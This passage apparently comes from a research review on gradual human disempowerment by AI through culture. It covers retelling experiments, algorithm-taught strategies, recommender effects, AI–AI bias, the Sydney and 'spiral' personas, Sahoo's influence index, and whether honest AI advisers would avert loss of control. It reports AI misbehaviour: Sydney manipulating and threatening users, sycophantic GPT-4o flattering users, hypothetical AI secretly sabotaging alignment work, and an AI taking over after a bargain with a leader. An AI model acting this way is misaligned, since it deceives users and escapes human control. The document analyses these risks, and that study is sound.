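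Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on its libraries, with 26 trackable details, including names, dates, survey results and a councilman's doubts about the budget. Each copy of the model passed the important parts on to the next. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while quotations, evidence and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. Asking the model to write a final version for a human reader recovered almost none of the missing details, because the text it was given no longer contained them.

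In the other chains, confident and hesitant texts both moved towards moderate confidence, and emotional texts became calmer. When a text contained several arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones dropped out. This loss of weaker arguments is a kind of selection, while the other results are changes in transmission.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either the original texts or the versions from after 100 steps of retelling. People found the retold versions more polished and credible, but remembered fewer facts from them and thought them less balanced. This is evidence of harm, since the readers knew less and had less reason to suspect it.

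It is harder to say how much of this happens outside the laboratory. A real news story rarely passes through 20 machines, let alone 100, and people also drop details and doubts when they retell things. Asking for the important parts encourages a model to leave things out, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) treats instructions like this as a threat to the validity of experiments on groups of AI agents. Readers can recover what was lost if they can open the original article. The problem is much more serious if nobody kept the original or if a person couldn't understand it, as with the audits in Christiano's 2021 story.

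Machine retelling doesn't always make things blander. Perez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield in which models, much like people, tended to pass on gender stereotypes and information about threats. But a chain of models retelling a text is a very simple form of society. The 2026 experiments by Das and colleagues, in which agents picked up goals from one another's notes, come closer to a culture of interacting agents, but the researchers had planted those goals. To show that such a culture was drifting on its own, researchers would have to let a population of agents work for months, starting with several competing practices, and see which ones spread and why.

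### Whether people keep what algorithms teach them

Machines also pass culture to people. Two experiments tested whether a solution found by an algorithm would survive after the algorithm was gone. In both, people moved through a network of points, gaining or losing money with each step. People dislike losses, so they tended to miss the best routes, which often began with them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm's contribution soon vanished, but *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it often lasted.

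| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 177 | 1,155 |
| Groups | 800 chains with an algorithm, 800 without | 15 populations with algorithms, 15 without |
| Players in each generation | 1 | 8 |
| The algorithm's skill | About as good as a person, with the opposite bias | Far better than most people |
| Whom people learned from | The previous player | A player they chose after seeing the scores |
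| Practice | Watched one solution | Watched, copied and then attempted four solutions |
| Result | The improvement was quickly lost | 9 of 15 populations kept the strategy to the end |

In the 2022 study, people copied the algorithm's moves less accurately when the moves involved a large early loss. In terms of the Price equation, transmission removed what the algorithm had added. In the 2026 study, people could see who was doing best, and about 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer available. The strategy also scored visibly higher, with up to 2,650 points compared with 2,000 for always taking the biggest immediate gain. Only one of the 600 people in the populations without algorithms discovered the strategy.

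In the 2026 experiment, the populations with algorithms ended with a generation of players whose chains of teachers all led back to a machine, and none to a human from the first generation. Yet the players weren't losing control of anything. They chose their teachers, they earned more, and in each generation about 30% to 50% of them could explain in writing that it was worth accepting losses early on. Learning that traces back to a machine is therefore weak evidence of disempowerment on its own.

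The experiment shows how fast machine-made practices can spread when people copy whatever scores best. Copying worked well there because the score was exactly what people wanted. If a company's AI found a way to increase quarterly profits that would ruin the company in ten years, copying the most successful companies would spread that too. In simulations, the 2026 team found that machine strategies failed to spread when rewards were too noisy for people to tell who was doing well. Rewards are this noisy in much of culture. It is hard to know, for example, whose way of raising children works best.

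Some words that chatbots favour have spread into speech, with no obvious reward for using them. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that speakers abruptly began to use words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" more often after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the talks may have been read from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, but that explanation is less likely for unscripted podcasts.

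This is clear evidence of change but not of harm, because saying "delve" doesn't make English worse. The change also didn't come entirely from machines, since the models learned the word from people. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats machine text as one more input to the ordinary, unplanned process by which languages change, and proposes ways to separate the machine's contribution from the rest. Words matter here mainly because they are easy to count. If people pick up vocabulary from chatbots without noticing, they may also pick up assumptions, as they did from the slanted writing assistants, but researchers can't detect that by counting words.

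### Which works reach people

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues compare recommendation algorithms to how people ordinarily learn from others. Sorting by popularity is like copying the majority, and recommending what similar customers liked is like asking a friend with the same taste. But with an algorithm, a company sets the rule for all its users at once, usually to keep them using its product.

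There is evidence that X's "who to follow" suggestions helped the most popular users most. Other research finds that algorithms built for engagement favour emotional and moralizing posts, which can increase hostility between groups and make people overestimate how much others approve of outrage. Creators then produce more of what the algorithms promote. This is the strongest evidence of harm from machine selection, though the machines are still selecting for human attention. Companies could use the same tools to promote posts that people on opposing sides both value. The people who run a platform have much more say than its users in what it promotes, so this looks more like some people losing influence to others than like humanity losing control.

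The argument of Kulveit and colleagues also requires machines to select culture by their own standards. The group suggests that AI might favour culture that is easy for AI systems to understand, easy for them to pass on, or beneficial to them. Kulveit helped to test a related idea in *AI–AI bias* (2025), in which Walter Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did.

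People also read the descriptions and didn't fully share the models' preference, so quality alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If AI assistants did most of the shopping, a potter who wrote her own product descriptions could lose sales to one who used a chatbot, even though customers might have liked her descriptions just as much. She would then have a reason to use a chatbot too. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened in a real market, and a developer could train the preference away once somebody had measured it. There is also no sign that the models were trying to help other AI systems. Familiar prose may be easier for them to process, which would have the same effect on the potter.

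How much these preferences matter depends partly on how much machine-written text there is. In 2025, the marketing company Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020. By late 2024, about half of new articles appeared to be mostly AI-written, and the share had then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and a figure from 2025 may already be out of date. In a separate analysis, Graphite found that people had written about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results, so AI articles made up a much smaller share of what readers were likely to find than of what was published. This supports Davidson's point that supply isn't everything, although here another machine, Google's ranking system, did most of the filtering.

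Text that people don't read may still affect the next generation of models. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a loop in which people's choices provide data for AI systems, which then influence what people choose next. It also cites research on "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models represent the original material less and less accurately, and rare kinds of text disappear first. Developers have strong reasons to prevent collapse, since it makes their products worse. But they may take less care to preserve a minor dialect than a model's ability to write code.

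*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that human preferences also influence how machine behaviour evolves, because people keep the systems they like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon brought it back for paying customers. Users therefore had a kind of control over the model's fate, though some of them had become attached to it.

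### Sydney and the spiral personas

Early in 2023, some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it would call itself Sydney, become emotional, and sometimes try to manipulate or threaten them. Users posted the conversations online, and newspapers covered them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the persona succeeded partly because it is easy for machines to represent and reproduce, though they add that it has done little harm.

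Sydney seems to have spread in 2023 mostly because people found it fascinating. If everyone had found it dull, the conversations would have stayed private, and later models would have had nothing to learn from. Ease of reproduction may explain why later models can imitate Sydney so readily, but showing selection would require evidence that Sydney became more common than other personas because models reproduced it more easily. Companies have mostly suppressed it in their public products.

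In the forum post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected examples of the "spiral" personas of 2025. These were chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, that claimed to have awakened and talked at length about spirals and recursion. Some users came to believe that they had found a conscious being and had a mission to help it. They posted its manifestos on Reddit, together with "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Other people pasted the seeds into their own chats, and some of them posted the results.

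This looks much more like reproduction. A persona produces a text, the text produces another persona, and the cycle can repeat without anyone training a new model. It also seems to have hurt people, since some of the users Lopez describes appear to have lost touch with reality. But her examples come from people who posted about their experiences, so we can't tell from them how common the harm was or how much of it the chatbots caused.

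The personas' favourite themes may not have come from their users. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no task and no human taking part, they nearly always turned to consciousness, and many of the conversations ended in expressions of gratitude and spiritual language. This suggests that at least one model tends towards roughly the same themes without a user's encouragement, though a different company made that model and the tendency may have a different cause.

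The spiral personas still needed people to copy and paste them from one chat to the next, so in this sense people remained the hosts. But selection for machine transmission can begin while people are doing all the copying, and it could have affected which seeds succeeded. Suppose one seed works in nine chats out of ten and another works in only one. Even if people find both equally exciting, the first will leave nine times as many converts to repost it.

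No one knows whether the selection Kulveit and colleagues have in mind did begin, because a collection of successful seeds leaves out the ones that failed. Researchers could find out by gathering a large sample of seeds with their posting dates, measuring how reliably each one works in several models, and separately asking people how appealing they find the text. If reliability in models predicted which seeds spread, even among seeds that people found equally appealing, that would be good evidence of this selection. If appeal explained nearly all of the spread, the spiral personas would be more like an ordinary craze.

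## Telling loss of control over culture from ordinary cultural change

Even good evidence that machines select culture by their own standards would not show whether people had lost anything. Suppose that after twenty years, hardly anyone in the town whose bakers use a chatbot wants the old bread back, because hardly anyone remembers it. A survey would find the residents very happy with their bread, even if they had lost something by the change.

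Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture could stop serving human preferences, but they acknowledge in a footnote that culture also shapes those preferences. Any culture that makes people want it therefore seems to serve their preferences. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this the reflexivity problem. People usually know when they have lost a job, but when their values change, they may just feel that they want something else.

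The same problem affects the evidence. *Who's in Charge?* found no sign in the Claude conversations it studied that anyone had made a moral judgement that went against their own values. This might be good news, but the paper looked for signs such as regret, which a user whose values had really changed would not feel.

### Four standards and five hard cases

A good standard should separate disempowerment from the ordinary ways in which culture changes. These cases make that difficult:

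- Printing spreads through Europe after 1450 and changes what people read, believe and fight about.
- Village children go to a new state school and grow up to disagree with their parents about marriage and religion.
- Ana spends four hours a day with an AI companion, is content and doesn't want to change anything.
- People write their own songs and newspapers and argue about politics as much as ever, but the AI systems that run companies and ministries ignore them.
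- An AI system persuades most of a country that a common pesticide is dangerous, and it is.

The table shows whether each case would count as disempowerment under four possible standards.

| Case | Present preferences | Preferences on reflection | Welfare | Ability to change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| State school | No, by the pupils' values | Depends what pupils would think if they knew both ways of life well | Usually not | Only if the pupils can't later change the school or leave |
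| Ana's companion | No | Depends what she would think if she knew how it worked | Depends on its effect on her life | Only if she couldn't stop |
| Culture without influence | Only if people mind | Probably | Not while people live well | Yes |
| True persuasion | No | No | No | Only if people couldn't have rejected a falsehood |

Present preferences are the easiest to measure, but they suffer most from the circularity. It is also unclear whose present matters. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses people who are deciding whether to have a child and expect parenthood to change their values. They could go by their current values or their later ones. Judging cultural change by later values brings the circularity back, while judging it by earlier values implies that almost every generation is harmed by the changes its children make. In 1492 the abbot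 Johannes Trithemius argued that monks should keep copying books by hand, and by his values the spread of printing was a loss.

Preferences on reflection are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This standard gives the right answer about the pesticide, because people who knew the relevant facts would still believe it was dangerous. It could also reveal a problem with Ana's companion, if she would be dismayed to learn that the company had tested hints about her friends to keep her talking. But people reflect using ideas from their culture, and the same person might reach different conclusions after hearing the arguments in a different order. Also, if AI systems directed all cultural change by working out what people would approve of and supplying it without asking, nobody would count as disempowered by this standard, unless people would have wanted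 to be asked.

Judging cultural change by its effect on people's welfare partly avoids the circularity. A culture that persuades people to starve is bad for them even if they approve of it, so this standard is well suited to detecting absolute disempowerment. It is much worse at detecting relative disempowerment, because people's lives may still be going well. It would also detect harm that has nothing to do with control, such as a bad diet that a community chose freely and could give up at any time.

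"Gradual disempowerment" most nearly means that people lose the ability to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't count dependence or temporary delegation as permanent disempowerment if people could still realistically regain their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes the ability to set new goals later.

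On this standard, how a change happened matters more than what changed. Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes this point in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of forum posts. Ammann compares someone who comes to love jazz by going to concerts out of curiosity with someone who comes to love it because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on them. Both end up with the same taste, but only the concertgoer could have stopped along the way. A third person comes to love jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them videos about it. This case is the most like ordinary use of AI, and Ammann finds it ambiguous.

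Ammann also warns that AI could prevent legitimate changes in values. If everyone took moral advice from models trained on today's opinions, people might stay satisfied for a century and never correct a mistake their grandchildren would otherwise have noticed.

A society can lose the ability to change course even if each person's choices look harmless. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. The paper doesn't count this person as disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That seems right for one person, but if everybody forgot, there would be nobody to relearn the skill from.

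Leaving a system may not undo its effects either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes to the right. The shift remained after they went back to the chronological feed. The users could leave at any time, and perhaps they kept following accounts they had come to enjoy. But the option to leave matters less if people's views have already changed by the time they use it.

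Even when an AI system persuades people of something true, whether they control their own opinions depends on what else it could have persuaded them to believe. In the conspiracy experiments, AI could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could refute them. If a system correctly tells people that a pesticide is harmful, but they would also have believed it if it had said the pesticide was safe, then they were lucky to learn the truth, and whoever controlled the system controlled their opinion.

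Some circularity remains, because people could keep every means of changing their culture and never want to use it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying minorities who already want something different. They can check whether these dissenters are able to find one another, live differently and win other people over, without having to work out what the majority would "really" want. A society could pass this test and still choose something awful, but that would be a mistake rather than disempowerment. The ability to change course therefore seems the best of the four standards for relative disempowerment. Welfare is a useful second check, since a culture that is killing people is an emergency even if they can still change it.

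### If nobody ever controlled culture

By this standard, though, most people in history look disempowered. A medieval peasant had little say over the village's religion or marriage customs, and nobody chose them on behalf of humanity either. If people never controlled culture, it is hard to see how they could lose control of it to AI.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that people blame AI for things that would happen anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he writes that "our default future was never going to be aligned". Human cultures vary enormously and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants, whether human or machine, will therefore probably have values that people today would dislike. In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that preventing this would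 require powers over descendants that no ancestors have had.

Hanson thinks something went wrong with culture before AI. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that culture stays adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in culture itself. Three centuries ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly, under strong selection pressure from war, famine and disease. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then, he thinks, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die, activists change them on purpose, and the world economy doubles in less than 20 years.

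Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Technology and business practices still improve quickly because a company can try a new one without asking anybody, but norms such as how many children to have are much harder for one person to change. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains that he thinks competition between cultures matters more than change within a culture, and that the same is true of species in biology. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, while insular groups such as the Amish double every twenty years, a rate that would multiply a group by about 33,000 over three centuries.

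If Hanson is right, one of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove had mostly gone already. But he probably exaggerates how well it worked. He says neighbours quickly replaced a culture that went wrong, whereas the New Guinea records suggest that this could take centuries. People can also welcome maladaptive changes. Hanson suggests that drift may be giving people more leisure, travel and democracy, which many would call progress.

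He also suggests that human-level AI could restore some of the lost selection pressure, but only if AI systems were free to evolve their own cultures independently of human ones. Selection would then benefit cultures that didn't need people, which is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The best reply to the objection is that culture depended on people, and this limited it even though nobody was in charge. No one designed the English language, but a word that everybody refused to use would disappear. People had something like a collective veto over culture, though they seldom used it deliberately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes a similar point about humanity's goals, which come from billions of people arguing and imitating one another. Until recently, ideas competed through conversation, gossip, the press and trade, but AI systems now increasingly determine which ideas reach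 people.

People have sometimes changed culture deliberately, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody ever controlled it. Reformers, for example, helped to end foot-binding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives an example from outside culture: people noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and saw the layer begin to recover.

Hanson asks why human descendants with strange values should worry people less than AI ones, and says that people who feel this way can't explain much of why they do. The difference is partly that human descendants would need food, water and breathable air whatever they believed, and machines wouldn't. That is a reason to expect humans to be able to survive in a human future, but not to expect that the future would be good or that the descendants would treat the older generation kindly.

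In 2026, a critic raised a different objection, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how well institutions served people to begin with. They start from the claim that society's systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, although a footnote adds that these systems needn't be just or satisfy people completely. The critic argues that American schools, media and government had already come to serve efficiency, audience figures and influential minorities. For example, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organized interests.

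This evidence doesn't establish how much control Americans had. Weak reading skills make it harder to follow politics, but they don't show who decides policy. Majorities can also get much of what they want just because elites often agree with them. But the critic's general point is important, because if institutions already served people badly, people have less to lose and may also be less able to notice the loss or prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion can still hold if people had little control to begin with, since it requires only that institutions respond to people to some extent and that AI would make them respond less. It would be a mistake to measure future losses as if institutions had served people well until ChatGPT came out.

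### What the proposed measures would detect

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed culture people make, how deep people's relationships with AI become, and how AI changes the way culture passes from one person to another. Sahoo has developed these ideas into a formal index of human influence over culture:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

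Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Production is the share of people's attention that goes to work made by humans. Selection is the share of decisions about what audiences see where a person has real authority to overrule the algorithm. Participation is the share of people's social time spent with other people instead of AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture.

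The culture without influence could score a perfect 1 on the index. Its people make all the songs and newspapers, choose what to publish and talk only to one another, but have no say in public decisions.

The participation score has a different problem. It can fall by the same amount whether a companion fills time someone used to spend alone or replaces time with friends, which are very different changes to a person's life. Suppose Ana used to see friends for one hour a day and spend her evenings alone. If she keeps that hour and adds four hours with her companion, her score falls from 1 to 0.2. It would fall just as far if she had been seeing friends for five hours a day and the companion had replaced four of those hours.

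The diversity score can even improve as human culture becomes less varied. Sahoo measures variety by entropy, which is 3 bits for works spread evenly over eight styles and 2 bits for works spread evenly over four. If human works are spread evenly over eight styles and AI works evenly over four of them, the score is 2/3. If human artists then abandon the other four styles, the score rises to 1. Sahoo recognizes that human diversity could shrink and proposes that citizens' assemblies reset the baseline.

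Under Sahoo's proposal, a score that falls by more than a set amount within 12 months triggers a review. If the limit were five percentage points, a score could fall by four points a year for ten years without exceeding it. The proposal also includes fixed warning levels, which would help, but someone has to decide where to set them. When a process is dangerous because it is gradual, these levels might matter more than the annual limit.

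Sahoo wants assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to set the weights and limits, and to decide on new kinds of AI before companies release them, so that members judge a system before it has changed what they want. This is a sensible way to reduce the circularity, but it works best the first time, since later members may have grown up with earlier systems. Sahoo also accepts that a community might freely choose AI-made culture that the index records as disempowerment. Sahoo would respect that choice but preserve the means to reverse it, which treats the ability to change course as more important than the score.

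These measures would mostly detect change, but they could be useful as early warnings, because a sudden fall in the time people spend together is worth investigating whatever the cause. To detect disempowerment, researchers would also need to record what people try to change and whether they succeed. For example, researchers could ask people which effects they would consider bad before they start using an AI companion. A year later, researchers could ask again, judge the results by both sets of answers, and check whether those who wanted to stop using the companion had managed to.

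Communities would need a similar test. When a school or town votes to keep AI out of some part of life, researchers could track how long the restriction lasts and what people give up to keep it, then compare it with earlier attempts to restrict television or smartphones. They would learn much less from a town where nobody tried to change anything, because its people might be content or might have stopped imagining that life could be different.

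## Whether honest AI advisers would prevent the loss

In many versions of these stories, people realize too late that they need to change course. One objection to all three accounts is that if AI systems reliably try to help their users and don't lie to them, the systems will warn people about the danger, and people will act while they still can.

### The case for relying on advisers

Shulman made this argument in 2021, during the debate about the production web. He pointed out that a few governments have most of the world's power. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, China had more than $14 trillion, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers don't blatantly lie, he argued, they will tell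 leaders that uncontrolled competition will kill them and everyone else. The leaders can then restrain their own companies, and the great powers are few enough to bargain with one another. They could accept a large economic cost and still stay ahead of smaller countries.

The argument holds only if the great powers act before AI lets small companies or countries match them in AI or in weapons of mass destruction. Shulman also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite having aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to see how competition between corporate boards could end in extinction unless AI systems had badly failed their own users.

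He had already argued, in a 2019 discussion of Christiano's post, that a partly aligned world would be unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse manipulation such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse it, they would eventually lose nearly all control over the future.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If disempowerment takes years, people can set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Systems that are aligned enough to make progress will help build better successors, which will make more progress. Systems that secretly sabotage the work are engaged in ordinary power-seeking. Davidson allows for a case in between, in which AI systems don't sabotage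 the work but aren't motivated to help with it either.

Facebook's pursuit of clicks also gives us reason to doubt that people would reverse manipulation as soon as they could. Companies already know how to rank posts by something other than engagement, but they make money from engagement. Better AI would make a reform easier to design, but it wouldn't necessarily give companies a reason to adopt it.

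### Boards that stop asking

Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive in the production web wouldn't sit down with the board and explain the situation. Critch answered that competition would already have led the board to cut back the meetings where this could happen. He mentioned antitrust law as one reason boards might fail to agree to keep these meetings.

This explains why a board would lose track of the company's decisions, but not why it would never hear a warning. Suppose an automated company makes a million decisions a day. Reviewing even one in a thousand would mean 1,000 reviews a day, and a rival that skipped them would be faster. But sending the board one page a year to warn that the company was on course to kill its own shareholders would take almost no time, and an AI chief executive that was trying to help would do it without being asked.

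Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar distinction in early 2025 when he challenged the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He expected people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running an organization, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. One of the paper's co-authors replied that once AI could simulate a human meeting in seconds, waiting hours or weeks for people to make an informed decision would be "organizational suicide". Greenblatt answered that people could let AI run the organization without approving each decision, and still ask whether they were about to lose control of it.

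The co-author then proposed a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided its people stay in charge. The co-author predicted that A would win and that A's people would no longer be in charge. Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still let B's people decide what to do with it later. Keeping them alive and in charge would reduce B's power very little, so B would have almost a 50% chance of winning.

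B does much worse if alignment isn't solved. In Greenblatt's example, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B spends a month on alignment work, which has a 50% chance of succeeding. To win with its people in charge, B has to start more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and the alignment work has to succeed. Its chance is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

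Greenblatt considers this a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment. He also thinks alignment would weaken B only once, whereas his opponent expects it to keep weakening B. A team that loses 10% of its relative strength once is 10% weaker decades later, but a team that loses 1% every year will have lost half its relative strength after about 69 years.

### Warnings that are true but not enough

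Leaders often ignore good advice. Someone replying to Davidson asked why politicians so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers now. Another participant compared future AI advisers to the UN's climate panel, whose reports set out the dangers of climate change but have not led to enough coordinated action. Shulman expects leaders to respond more as they have to the threat of nuclear war, because they would be trying to prevent their own imminent deaths.

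Whether nuclear war or climate change is the better comparison probably depends on what people stand to lose. Absolute disempowerment would threaten leaders' lives, so it resembles nuclear war, at least if they can see it coming. Relative disempowerment could leave them rich and comfortable while humans lost control of the future, so it seems closer to climate change. A co-author of the paper imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI takes over and does as it pleases. The AI could be completely honest about these terms, and if enough leaders accepted them, others might have to follow to stay powerful enough to matter. Davidson agrees that advisers are more likely to give too little warning of a disappointing future than of everyone's death.

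Honest advisers can also be mistaken. A commenter on the production web described leaders who let AI systems handle military strategy because they overestimate the systems' skill at bargaining. The systems commit to automatic retaliation, tell the leaders, and sincerely advise that this is the safest policy. Then a crisis triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to such incompetent systems, and he expected any AI trusted with nuclear weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. The commenter was less sure, because people who see a system outperform them in many fields may assume it is better in this one too.

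This problem could also affect slower kinds of disempowerment. Companies may pay mostly for skills that show quick results, so AI could become excellent at engineering and sales before it can predict what a new technology will do to a society over thirty years. An honest AI adviser might then fail to warn people because it had not predicted the harm.

### Whether people would choose honest advice

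Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own objection, a scenario in which companies sell AI that flatters its users and their political side because the market responds to what people like in the short term. Truthful systems make the companies look bad, so the companies stop offering them on some topics. Company leaders don't want to admit this and end up relying on the same untruthful systems. A minority still seeks honest advice, but others treat its warnings as attacks.

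He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought it not very likely. AI has to be accurate where people can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to matters they can't check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest answers, and a company could keep a truthful model for its own use.

Evidence from 2025 supports the claim that people reward flattery. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's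 other tests looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the update, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, sycophantic answers about a personal conflict made participants more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

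Developers can reduce sycophancy when they try. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5% for the earlier model. But many users rejected GPT-5 in favour of GPT-4o. Sycophancy also still occurred in December, when Claude agreed with the user in most of its conversations that could distort the user's beliefs.

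These findings don't show that AI would conceal a catastrophe, because agreeing with someone about a quarrel is very different from hiding a threat to everyone's life. A more relevant test would give an AI adviser a plan that raised a company's profits but gradually took control away from its board. Researchers could vary how attached the user was to the plan and see whether the adviser still pointed out the loss of control without being asked. They would also need to follow real boards to find out whether those boards kept the advisers that pointed it out.

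Sycophancy also reveals a gap in Shulman's argument, which requires advisers that tell people important things they would rather not hear. Some users want reassurance, and an intent-aligned system might give it to them. Whether or not such candor is part of intent alignment, companies have to build advisers that offer it, and customers have to keep using them.

### Whom the adviser serves

Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025) describes some common reactions to the paper. One is to move the hard part of the problem somewhere else. People who hear that automation will weaken workers say that the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say that culture and democratic institutions will protect people. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these protections may weaken together. Another reaction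 is to say that either future aligned AI will solve the problem or people are doomed anyway.

Kulveit replies that powerful companies and governments will create the most capable systems, so this aligned AI probably won't be a personal representative that each user runs at home. By the time these systems arrive, weaker AI will already have changed what the institutions want and how much they need people. An adviser might therefore be faithful to an institution whose aims had diverged from those of its members.

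Duvenaud gives the example of a government that deploys an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its written principles to emphasize world peace, while others want them to put the nation first. The factions keep editing the principles until they are muddled, and the system ends up serving the growth of one power structure and permanently marginalizing everyone else. It could answer every question truthfully and still not work on behalf of the people it had marginalized.

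The same institutions could limit what an honest adviser does after giving a warning. Kulveit imagines an adviser that accurately tells a user that people are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The adviser then declines to help with the reform because its overseers would consider this illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

Greenblatt thinks people at the top would notice if an institution's AI was about to disempower them. Shareholders and officials want to keep their power, and he doesn't expect them to ask AI to serve an abstract mission instead of their own interests. Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control leaders have even now. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money mostly in return for serving the institution, and may sincerely believe that its interests are the right ones.

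Kulveit's point seems strongest for ordinary members of an institution. A citizen or small shareholder has much less chance than a president of getting the institution's AI to take their side. A president might well demand a personally loyal AI system, though Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist this, since it would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

In 2025, Greenblatt suggested that people should have aligned AI representatives to help them use the power they currently have. Critics doubted that this would protect those who most needed it. Someone would have to train the representatives and pay to run them for people with no income. The government could require them to put the law first, then change the law. A citizen might have one modest model while the state ran tens of thousands of better ones. Even a very capable representative would have little to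 bargain with if its client owned nothing and nobody needed the client's work.

### Bargaining between honest advisers

Even if everyone had a capable and loyal adviser, the advisers would still have to reach agreements with one another. Duvenaud says the empirical question for him is whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". In an arms race, AI diplomats might find a settlement that human diplomats had missed. But they might also compete to make threats they couldn't take back, or the weaker side might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of being outmanoeuvred later.

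Kosoy is more optimistic. She argued in the production web debate that people with aligned AI could ask it to design AI that was better at cooperating, and that AI systems would have a reason to become more cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. Davidson also expects agreement to be fairly easy, because only a few leaders have to agree and they will deal with one another repeatedly.

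A standard example from game theory shows why repetition helps. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing is always better in a single year. But suppose each country will hold back until the other cheats, and then race forever. If p is the chance that the game continues for another year, holding back is worthwhile when:

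3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

This is true when p is at least 50%. If cheating takes two years to discover instead of one, p has to be at least about 71%. If a one-year lead lets the winner dominate permanently, the loser can never retaliate, so repetition doesn't protect the agreement.

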